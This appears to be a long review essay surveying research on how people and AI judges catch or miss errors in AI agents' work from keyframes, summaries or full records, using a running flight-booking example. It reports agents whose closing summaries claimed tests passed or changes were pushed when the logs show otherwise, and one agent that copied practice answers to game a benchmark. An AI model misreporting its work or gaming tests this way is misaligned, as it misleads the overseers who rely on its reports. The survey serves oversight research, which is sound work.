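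In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues also found that checklists made little difference. They reused the changes and defects from Baum and colleagues, hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India, and analysed the results of 67. The group with no guidance found 7.0% of the defects on average, and the group with an 18-item checklist found 9.7%. A third group found 7.3% using a guided version of the checklist, which went through the code one class or method at a time and highlighted the part to check.

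There were hints of an effect on individual changes. In the small change, the guided group found 20% of the defects and the group without guidance found 7%. In one of the large changes, the ordinary checklist group found 4% and the group without guidance found 1%. But the researchers tested several outcomes on several changes, and a few such differences can arise by chance. The guided group took 82 minutes on average for all three reviews, compared with 51 minutes for the group without guidance.

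The bigger problem was that reviewers found so few defects. Across all groups, they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones. The median was zero for every change. Most participants had little or no experience of code review, and 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. A good view and a bad one give about the same result when reviewers miss nearly every defect, or when the defects are so obvious that everyone finds them. Fregnan and colleagues tried out their materials on 15 people beforehand, and about half of the participants in the main experiment found each defect, which left room for a difference in either direction.

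### When the view leaves out the evidence

In all these experiments, reviewers had access to the code that contained the defects, but a condensed view may leave the evidence out. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested how missing evidence affects reviews of software design documents. All the reviewers were AI models, so the detection rates can't be used to predict how people would do, but the same method of planting and sorting defects would work with people.

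The Elephant-Goldfish Model is a Google method for designing software with AI. One AI session, the elephant, works out a design with a developer over a long conversation. A new session, the goldfish, then reviews the written design without having seen the conversation. Farrag took 47 public design documents, had an AI write a matching conversation for each, and had another plant nine defects per document, three of each kind:

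- **Omitted decisions.** The document leaves out something agreed in the conversation.
- **Agreement conflicts.** The document contradicts something agreed in the conversation. For example, it gives commands five minutes to expire when the developer had asked for 60 seconds.
- **Document-visible defects.** The document is wrong or incomplete on its own terms, for example because it promises ten events and lists twelve.

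Every document went through all four main conditions, so differences between documents couldn't favour any one condition. In two conditions, the same AI model reviewed each document three times, either with the conversation or without it. That makes 423 chances to find each kind of defect.

| Kind of defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decisions | 401 (94.8%) | 264 (62.4%) |
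| Agreement conflicts | 416 (98.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Document-visible defects | 370 (87.5%) | 374 (88.4%) |

Farrag tested the agreement conflicts on AI reviewers that had only the document and rejected any that they flagged, so the 0.2% is a result of how the conflicts were selected. It confirms that the evidence for these defects was missing from the document. Researchers could do the same with keyframes by checking that people who see only the frames can't detect an error that the frames are supposed to leave out.

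The omitted decisions didn't go through this filter, and the model found 62% of them from the document alone. A document can contain clues to what it omits. For example, if a design calls for event logging but doesn't mention what happens during tests, a careful reader may ask about it. Reviewers can therefore sometimes detect an error even when a view leaves out the direct evidence, so experimenters need to test whether each error is detectable.

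The extra reading did no measurable harm to detection of the document-visible defects. Farrag had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 15 percentage points as equivalent, and the plausible range for this difference ran from about 3 points in one direction to 4.5 in the other. This result is more informative than the null result for ChatGPT's reviews, which left a large effect possible. However, a person watching hours of footage may lose concentration in a way that an AI model reading a few thousand extra words does not.

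Combining the three kinds of defect would have hidden these differences. The model found 50.4% of all the defects from the document alone, but Farrag had selected a third of the full set to be undetectable without the conversation.

Someone also has to decide whether a reviewer's comment matches a planted defect. Farrag used AI judges for this and tested them in two ways. Some of the defects on the judges' list were shams that nobody had planted, and some of the comments were artificial ones written to match a planted defect. The judges wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 shams and recognised 3,362 of 3,384 artificial comments. If f is the share of shams credited, s the share of artificial comments recognised and p the observed detection rate, then:

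adjusted detection rate = (p − f)/(s − f)

With judges this accurate, the adjustment leaves the figure at 62.4%. If f were 10% and s were 90%, it would rise to 65.5%. The same test would work for human judges.

Finally, Farrag gave the reviewers 11 documents that each contained a natural defect, which the project's developers had later fixed. The model with the document alone flagged 4 of the 11 (36%), and the other conditions flagged between 3 and 5. The rate for planted document-visible defects was 88%, which suggests that the planted ones were easier to find. But the sample is tiny, and the Wilson interval for the 36% runs from 15% to 65%.

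### From code to recordings

Much of this also applies to recordings. Researchers could show one group full footage of the Boston booking and another group keyframes, with the same wrong date and the same insurance in both. They could ask everyone to check the booking as they would check any agent's work, and reveal the planted errors at the end. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a difference in how many errors the groups missed would come from the format or from chance.

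A difference between the full footage and keyframe groups could also come from people dropping out. In the study by Baum and colleagues, 41 of the 76 people who started online didn't finish. Full footage takes longer to review than keyframes, so impatient people may be more likely to abandon it. That would leave a larger share of patient reviewers in the full footage group and make full footage look better than it is.

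The effect of an error's position is harder to study in a recording than in code. Fregnan and colleagues could swap two files by renaming them, but some steps in a recording can't be reordered. An agent has to choose a flight before it can pay for one, for example. To find out whether reviewers miss more errors near the end, researchers would need to plant similar errors early in some sessions and late in others.

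The biggest difference is that code stays still. A reviewer can look at a line for as long as they like and scroll back to compare it with the documentation. In a video, June 13 may be visible for two seconds, and a reviewer who is looking at the price will miss it unless they rewind. Replays made of separate screenshots are closer to code, because the reviewer decides when to move on. In a video, how long evidence stays on screen depends partly on the agent's pace, so researchers would need to log pauses, rewinds and playback speed to know how long each reviewer had to see it. They would also need a different rule for counting detections, because a comment on code is attached to a particular line, while someone watching a video may not stop it until several seconds after the error, when the screen shows something else.

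## Audits of what summaries and keyframes leave out

Researchers can check what a condensed view contains without recruiting reviewers. For sessions with a complete log, they compare the log with the summary or keyframes and count what is missing. This takes little enough effort to do for thousands of sessions.

### How much of the log a summary mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) audited the messages that coding agents write when they finish a job. They used 5,851 sessions by real developers, which contained 355,942 actions such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The software around the agent logs these actions, but the agent writes the closing message itself, which makes it an agent-labelled summary.

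A language model split each summary into separate claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim)/(all actions in the log)

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable summary, so a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions on average.

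The counting method accounts for part of the omission rate because it matches each claim to at most one action. A claim such as "updated the date format in all twelve files" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims. For a session and summary of those lengths, the omission rate can't fall below 93%, however informative the claims are.

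They also measured recoverability, which is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the summary alone. A model read only the summary and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) and recall (the share of the log's actions that are on the list):

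F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The mean F1 was 0.202. A low F1 doesn't mean that the summary was wrong, because the score also depends on how many actions the summary lists. If a summary lists four actions, all correct, and the log has 59, precision is 100% but recall is 6.8%, which gives an F1 of 0.13.

### Summaries that follow the plan instead of the work

Many agents state a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, log and summary from each of 2,327 sessions to sequences of action types. They calculated how much of the summary's sequence appeared in order in the plan, then subtracted how much of it appeared in the log. A positive result means the summary resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

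The median was zero, so summaries in general weren't skewed towards the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled that plan (correlation of 0.55).

Some of that correlation is built into the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything that fits the plan also fits the log and the result can't be positive. The positive results among agents that strayed furthest from their plans are better evidence. Logs were typically about ten times as long as plans, so a summary had more chances to fit the log.

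The comparison used types of action and ignored details such as dates. It can't show whether an agent that planned to book June 3 but booked June 13 would still report June 3, which is the kind of drift a reviewer should worry about.

### A judge that believed the agent

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3% of them. To check the model, they coded 99 of the claims by hand without looking at its verdicts. They accepted 36 of these claims, while the model accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 they had rejected.

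The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each accepted a claim, they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was (0.556 − 0.455)/(1 − 0.455) = 0.185, which is very low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3%. The omission figure is safer, because a model that errs in the agent's favor can only match too many actions, which understates omission.

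The hand coding found summaries that described work the agent had not done. One stated that all tests passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported sending changes to the shared repository, which the agent never did.

### Omitting actions and omitting errors

Omission measures the share of actions that a summary leaves out, so an omission of 0.906 doesn't mean that summaries hide 90.6% of errors. Suppose the Boston booking took 60 actions. The summary "chose June 13, added $29 travel insurance, paid" mentions three of them, so its omission is 95%, yet it reveals both errors. A summary that listed 50 scrolls, clicks and page loads but left out the date and the insurance would have an omission of 17% and wouldn't reveal either error.

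A false description can even improve the score. If a summary says "Searched flights for the requested date" when the agent searched a different date, the search still counts as mentioned because the log contains a search. If the website ticked the insurance box in advance, the log contains no action for it, so leaving the insurance out of the summary doesn't count as an omission.

The coding sessions also suggest that omission has little to do with errors. When developers later changed or removed lines the agent had written, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher. (This is a crude test, since people also change code that works.)

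An audit of coverage must start with a list of known errors and check whether the view shows the evidence for each. The 86.3% page recall that Zhang and colleagues reported is a similar measure, but it counts evidence for an answer instead of errors. Even a perfect audit gives only a lower bound on the miss rate, because it measures c in the two-part formula but not d1, the detection rate when the evidence is shown. It can rule out a view that omits too much, but showing that a view works requires a test with reviewers. For example, if keyframes cover 90% of errors and reviewers never guess, reviewers will miss at least 10% of errors, and they will miss 55% if they notice only half of the errors shown.

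### Evidence that agents had and ignored

A short view could still have high coverage if it contained the right evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. A language model read each run in full and traced the failure to the original error. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed.

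Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent received it but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A view that included this evidence could expose most of the errors in a few lines or frames. The agent probably shouldn't choose them, because an agent that ignored a warning while working is unlikely to include it in the summary. The last few screenshots are also a poor choice, because the median error began 18% of the way into the run, even though it surfaced much later.

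The other 27 runs had no such evidence before the failure. A reviewer might still catch some of those errors in the final answer or from their own knowledge, but full footage doesn't always have 100% coverage, although the earlier invented table assumed it did.

The 72% is a rough figure. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well the model's annotations agree with a person's, and contradictions are easier to find when you already know that a run failed. They also included no successful runs. If successful runs also often contain apparent contradictions, a view that highlights contradictions will cause false alarms. The model worked from text logs, so the results don't cover small visual evidence such as a ticked box.

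### How software chooses keyframes

Most ways of choosing keyframes use one or more of four rules. Here is how each would probably handle the Boston booking.

| Rule | June 13 | Box the agent ticks | Box the website ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Likely to appear, since several screens show it | Depends on luck | Depends on luck |
| Large screen changes | Likely to appear when a page loads | Easily lost | Appears if visible when the page loads |
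| After every action | Appears | Appears | Appears if visible after an action |
| Relevance to the request | Likely to appear | Appears only if the frame is relevant for another reason | Appears only if the frame is relevant for another reason |

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined two of these rules in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*. They took one screenshot after each action and, if there were more than 100, sampled 100 at even intervals. For a session with 195 screenshots, that removes 95. The date would still appear, but a box visible in only one screenshot would have about a 51% chance of being kept.

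Taking a frame after every action is the safest of the four rules for this booking, but it hardly shortens the review, because a session with 195 actions still has 195 frames. It can also miss events between actions, such as a fare-change notice that disappears after a few seconds.

A rule based on screen changes tends to miss small details. A 20 by 20 pixel tick box takes up 0.04% of a 1280 by 720 screenshot, so ticking it won't trigger a rule that requires a large change. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing small patches of the screen. One of their two filters discards a patch if it is nearly identical to the last version it kept, so a new tick should get through. The other removes large uniform areas, and they suspect it occasionally discards faint details that matter.

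*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI judge called WebJudge that selects screenshots by relevance. A language model first lists the key requirements in the user's request. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance to the task, and WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, a model uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the action log to decide whether the agent succeeded.

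The instructions tell the model to list only requirements that the request explicitly states. For the booking, these would be Seattle, Boston and June 3. This helps preserve evidence of the wrong date, because the calendar and the search results are clearly relevant. Insurance isn't on the list, so the frame showing it is kept only if it also shows something relevant, such as the payment form. Even then, a judge checking the flight against those requirements could easily ignore the insurance.

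The Universal Verifier, an AI verifier that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, rates every screenshot against each success criterion separately and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so that no single criterion takes up the whole selection. In a session they describe as typical, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it kept 10 screenshots for closer analysis. It also checks separately for side effects, because nobody can list in advance every unrequested thing an agent might do.

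### AI judges that see selected screenshots

Giving these frames to an AI judge tests whether they contain enough information for it to reach the right verdict. Xue and colleagues compared AI verdicts with human ones on runs from six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. All three judges used o4-mini. WebJudge, which received these frames, agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 79.5% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot and 78.7% for one that saw all the screenshots.

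The final screenshot often isn't enough to judge whether an agent succeeded. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message confirming a flight to London, which doesn't show whether the agent picked the right date. A judge given all the screenshots did no better, and the reason is less clear. Too many images may have overwhelmed the model, but this judge also read the agent's closing answer, which often contained false claims, and it had no action log. The seven-point gap between it and WebJudge therefore can't all be attributed to WebJudge's selection of screenshots.

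Overall agreement also doesn't show how many failed runs a judge accepts. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly accepting 7 and wrongly rejecting 14. The reported false positive rate of 4.7% is 7 out of all 150 runs, so the share of failed runs that the judge accepted must be higher.

Rosset and colleagues do report that share. They ran three judges, all using GPT-5.2, on the 106 recordings that outside annotators had labelled:

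| Judge | Screenshots used | Agreement with people | Wrong runs accepted | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | All, or the last 30 in long runs | 74% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | Most relevant to the task | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | Most relevant to each criterion | 88% | 8% | 31% |

When both used the same model, WebJudge had no clear advantage over the judge that received all the screenshots. The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer wrong runs, but it also has more detailed criteria, scores each run twice and checks for side effects. Rosset and colleagues credit its screenshot scoring, but estimate that better criteria produced about half of the improvement during development. The verifier's agreement with the annotators rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63 after the annotators had seen its reasoning.

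Lù and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same models in two ways. The judge either received the whole recording at once or could search it and choose which screenshots to open. On the harder recordings, GPT-5.5 accepted 19.3% of the wrong runs and rejected 43.6% of the good ones when it received everything, compared with 10.0% and 28.2% when it could search. Both kinds of mistake became rarer, so the model hadn't simply become stricter.

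Other models didn't benefit in the same way from choosing their own screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy on good and bad runs hardly changed. Qwen 3.6 27B accepted slightly fewer bad runs, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 6.2% to 24.7%. A judge that can go back for another screenshot also has an advantage over a person with a fixed set of keyframes, much like a reviewer who can open the full footage when something looks odd.

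More screenshots can help one model and hurt another. In an older test, *SEAgent* compared judges that saw only the last screenshot with judges that saw them all. With all the screenshots, the share of accepted runs that had actually succeeded rose from 46.3% to 74.6% for GPT-4o but fell from 41.5% to 26.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In terms of the formula, the extra images raised c for both judges, but the Qwen model seems to have lost more from a lower d1 than it gained from a higher c.

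Song and colleagues trained a model to judge sequences of screenshots. It gave the right verdict on 84.7% of 789 test recordings, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. Many of the wrong recordings were good sessions that the researchers had paired with a mismatched instruction written by a model, so these figures don't quite measure agreement with human reviewers.

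The paper concludes that a full sequence works better than a few snapshots, but much of the gain came from training. On recordings of people using Ubuntu, the trained model was right 84.0% of the time. The untrained version scored 69.0% with the sequence and 55.0% with only the final screenshot and a list of actions. On Mac and Windows recordings, the untrained model did no better with the sequence (66.5%) than with the final screenshot (68.0%).

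Text written by the agent can also distract a judge from the screenshots. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 runs with human verdicts. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screen and accepted failed runs much more often than they rejected successful ones.

Having a separate model write the account doesn't fully solve this. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge compared several attempts at the same task by reading descriptions that a model had written from the screenshots. The researchers examined 12 cases in which the judge had picked a bad attempt over a good one. In 8 of them, the description was wrong, for example because the model had misread small text on the screen.

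## Studies of people checking condensed records of agents' work

Measuring how many errors human reviewers miss requires studies of people, although AI judges can review thousands of recordings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code, and the user can watch, step in or come back later. Its record of a session is close to full footage, with screenshots at regular intervals, a text entry for every action, and a button that jumps from an entry to the matching screenshot. The record also includes machine-written summaries of each group of actions, so even a reviewer with the full record has a kind of agent-labelled summary.

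### Errors people missed with the whole record open

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These are failures of the person and the agent together. They aren't miss rates, because a participant could notice an error and still fail to fix it.

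Misses can be counted for one error in the aquarium task. In six sessions the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, which gives a miss rate of 50%, although with so few cases the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 81%.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Buyers must tick a box on the aquarium's website to claim the resident price, and the agent left it empty. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Leaving a box empty adds nothing to the action log, and neither does leaving an insurance box that a website ticks in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted such defaults as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so they would have counted more errors under a stricter rule.

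Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. A seeded-error study would count this as a miss unless the instructions asked reviewers to report every error, including those they considered acceptable.

### Three kinds of summary

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter views for their second study. The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view explains the answer in a short paragraph whose underlined phrases open screenshots. The specification view has a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. For the Boston booking, "flight on June 3" would be a requirement, and "the traveller wants insurance" could appear as an assumption if whoever wrote the list noticed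 it.

The researchers made these views by hand but followed the agent's account. If the agent wrote that it had met a requirement, they ticked that requirement even if the claim was false, so the views contained the kind of error that makes an agent-labelled summary risky.

Participants reviewed finished sessions and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

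| View | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The miss rates were therefore about 61%, 48% and 35%. These rates don't establish that the specification view is best, because each view was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong outputs per view. If one of those two errors happened to be easy, and reviewers caught it 90% of the time instead of 40%, the view's miss rate would fall by 25 points, which is nearly the entire gap between the flowchart and the specification.

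Participants also spent longer with the specification view and went back to the original record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. The extra time or the original record, which was available throughout, may have helped them catch some of the errors.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the Boston booking would also look reasonable, because searching, choosing a fare and paying are the right steps in the right order whatever date the agent booked. Four participants cited the supporting evidence displayed, and several hadn't opened all the screenshots behind a claim.

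Participants ranked the full record last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the views by how well each view would support checking put it first.

### The same misses with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification view into the full record. One interface showed all the screenshots and all the agent's text. The other added highlights, a short summary, and lists of requirements and assumptions that linked to the relevant points in the record. Because both interfaces contained the full record, the comparison tested whether these additions help people notice what is in it.

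Twelve new participants each reviewed four sessions with each interface, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. The researchers rotated the tasks, so an easy set couldn't favour one interface as it could in the second study. Participants judged 72.9% of the outputs correctly with the full record and 77.1% with the new interface.

The paper doesn't report how many of the mistakes were misses, but readers can work it out from its table of average times and confidence ratings. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, 24 of them on wrong outputs, so the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments. With the full record, participants who rejected a right output had a mean confidence of 1.50 out of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, produce those figures, so there were 2 false alarms and participants accepted the other 22 right outputs. The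 remaining 13 of the 35 correct judgments must be errors caught, which means participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong outputs.

With the new interface, the table has no entry for rejected right outputs, so participants accepted all 24. Their other 13 correct judgments were errors they caught, and they missed 11. As a check, weighting the average times by these counts gives overall means of 232.87 and 221.28 seconds, which match the published figures exactly.

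| | Full record | Full record with signposts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| False alarms | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

By this calculation, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The signposts may still have affected misses, because with only 24 wrong outputs per interface, a true difference of 25 points in either direction could produce identical miss rates.

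The confidence ratings are more worrying, because with the new interface, people who wrongly accepted an output were about as confident as people who rightly accepted one (4.82 against 4.71). With the full record, people who wrongly accepted an output were less confident (3.64 against 5.05), and a company could use that gap to send low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer.

This sample is also small. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved when catching an error includes zero. The checklist's green ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence, because they appeared wherever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, and a row of them is reassuring even when one is wrong. Confidence is a poor guide to misses in other settings too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that confidence stayed flat across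 coding tasks while detection of defects varied substantially.

### Showing only the pages behind the answer

Zhang and colleagues' HANSEL selects part of the record for the reviewer to see. It turns the raw log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its stated reasoning, its action and the page's address, and groups consecutive steps at the same address into a single page. A language model then receives the user's request, the agent's answer and these pages. It picks the pages a person would need to trace how the agent reached the answer, and the exact words or settings to highlight, such as a search term or a price filter. HANSEL then opens the chosen pages in a live browser, repeats the agent's searches and clicks on them, and marks the chosen details in red.

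Human annotators had also marked as evidence 80.2% of the pages HANSEL picked. Its recall was 86.3%, so it missed about 29 of the 211 pages they had marked. The annotators rejected 86 of its 532 highlights, including some that presented the agent's own reasoning as text from the page.

HANSEL also leaves out plans that the agent abandoned. This makes sense for explaining an answer, but an agent can do damage on a path it later gives up. If the agent reserved a seat with one airline and then booked with another, HANSEL would probably drop the first airline's pages, including the record of the reservation. Another drawback is that live pages show the website as it is now, so a fare may differ from the one the agent saw.

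Fourteen people from a university each checked eight agent answers, four right and four wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the answers, and an ordinary chat display with the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited for the other half. The step-by-step log was available in both. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or replacing it.

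Reviews that ended in a correct answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL, compared with 168 seconds with the ordinary display, and participants found reviewing with HANSEL less effort. They also submitted more correct answers with HANSEL, 46 out of 56 compared with 42, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The statistical model is compatible with effects ranging from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by seven.

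Results split by whether the agent was right or wrong matter more for miss rates. When the agent was wrong, participants ended up with the correct answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL (68%) and 17 of 28 with the ordinary display (61%), a difference of only two trials. The other 9 and 11 trials were not necessarily misses, because a participant might have realised that the agent was wrong without finding the right answer in time. When the agent was right, participants ended up with the correct answer in 27 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 25 of 28 with the ordinary display.

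Participants' impressions were much more favourable. They rated HANSEL 4.00 out of 5 for helping them identify problems in the agent's answer, and the ordinary display 2.57. Their average confidence in their answers rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants accepted the answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected kinds of action, without looking closely at whether it had carried them out correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had seen the same habit with the flowchart.

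Zhang and colleagues used the screen recordings to track every move between parts of the interface in the reviews that ended correctly. With HANSEL, 5 of 249 moves led to the full log, compared with 33 of 272 with the ordinary display. Reviewers given a condensed view at a company may not open the full footage, even when it is one click away.

### Looking things up is a different task

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) also found in *AgentGUI* that a better display saves time. Eight people answered questions about agents' research sessions, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the new display, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard display. One session with a score of 50% lowered the standard display's average score.

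People answering these questions knew what to look for, and the quiz included hints about where to find it. A reviewer of the Boston booking who is asked "Which date did the agent choose?" will probably give the right answer, June 13. Ordinary checking is harder because nobody prompts the reviewer to look at the date.

In one session, the agent was supposed to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. It broke the rules by copying the practice answers into its instructions, then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. The session would have been a good test of whether participants would notice the copying without a prompt, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this.

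### Supervising an agent while it works

Live supervision adds a complication because the reviewer can change what the agent does. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four different strategies. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with equally strong gains in people's success at intervening once such an action was visible.

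A miss rate would not show the benefit of a strategy that leads agents to take fewer problematic actions. Suppose agents take 20 problematic actions under one strategy and 10 under another, and people stop half of them in each case. The miss rate is 50% for both, but the first strategy lets 10 bad actions through and the second only 5. A finished recording contains the same errors in every view, so any difference in how many are missed has to come from the reviewers. Recordings are therefore better for comparing views, though they can't show how much harm a supervisor would have prevented by intervening earlier.

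A supervisor can also look successful by stopping the agent too often. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden at the bottom of a page. Supervising made them less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they often avoided the designs by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which would also end some tasks that were going well.

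Participants in the same study concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. The display put the agent's written plan next to its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Anyone reviewing full footage at normal speed is likely to have similar problems. Screenshots that a reviewer can page through would remove the time pressure, but a reviewer reading a summary beside them may still look only at what the summary mentions.

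### What the study set-ups do to the miss rates

Participants in the HANSEL study and in the third Magentic-UI study could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. With the ordinary display, 10 of the 42 successful reviews in the HANSEL study began in an outside browser, before the participant had looked at the record or gone back to the agent's answer. A reviewer who works this way can catch an error even if the view leaves it out completely.

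Web access can make a bad selection of keyframes look almost as good as a careful one, because reviewers can redo the task and catch errors that the frames don't show. In the invented example from the first section, reviewers caught only 10% of the errors not shown, and missed 48% of all errors with the weaker keyframes and 27% with the better ones. If they caught 60% of the errors not shown, the formula would give miss rates of 28% and 22%, and the gap between the two sets of keyframes would shrink from 21 points to 6.

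Redoing an agent's task to check it is unrealistic for many real jobs. Someone can repeat a search for the cheapest apartment, but not a purchase or a message to a customer. People also delegate tasks to save time, so few would redo them all. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checks and rules of thumb. Study participants probably check more carefully than they would at work, because they know that someone is watching.

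Both studies also set a five-minute limit, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues only reminded people when the time was up. A limit favours whichever view is faster to read. The sessions were also short. Those in the set that Zhang and colleagues drew their tasks from averaged 12 steps, compared with a median of 121 in *AgentHorizon*. Five minutes may be enough to check 12 steps, but someone checking 121 would have about two and a half seconds for each.

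All of the errors in these experiments were natural, which makes them realistic, but the researchers could only use errors that the agents happened to make. The second and third Magentic-UI studies and the HANSEL study used 14 wrong outputs in total, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change the results a great deal. Adding participants wouldn't help much, since they would be judging the same mistakes. The researchers also couldn't show one group a session with an error and another group the same session without it.

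Nearly all of these outputs were wrong answers to a question, such as a price or the name of an apartment building. None of the three studies measured whether reviewers notice an action that nobody requested when the main result is correct. The insurance in the Boston booking is that kind of error, and it is still unknown how often people reading a finished record miss such errors.

The number of participants is a further limit. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 and the HANSEL study had 28. A study would need about 375 judgments of wrong outputs for each view to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 46% to 36%, even if all the judgments were independent.

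### Which comparisons researchers have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have planted errors in agent recordings and compared how many of them reviewers miss with full footage, keyframes and agent-labelled summaries. The closest experiments on agent records used errors the agents had made themselves and let every participant open the full record, so none tested people who had only keyframes or only the agent's closing report. Such reports typically mention about a tenth of the logged actions.

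Researchers have used planted errors to compare formats, but in much shorter material. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and most contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Each participant reviewed ten solutions in one of four display formats, decided whether each was correct, and pointed to the faulty step if it wasn't.

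People who read plain text scored 73.5%. Those who could move through the solution one step at a time, with colour-coded numbers, scored 80.6%. People scored 82.5% with a version that looked like computer code and 85.6% with a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the three interactive displays, taking 58 to 60 seconds per solution instead of 65. All four formats kept the content of the solution, so nobody missed an error because it had been cut. Presentation alone can evidently help people catch more errors in less time, at least when the whole record fits on one screen.

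More structure doesn't always help, though. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people AI reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some examples. They counted how often participants picked the step with the error and how often participants reported an error in correct reasoning.

| Format | Found the planted error | False alarms | Chose it as their favourite |
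|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority choice from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
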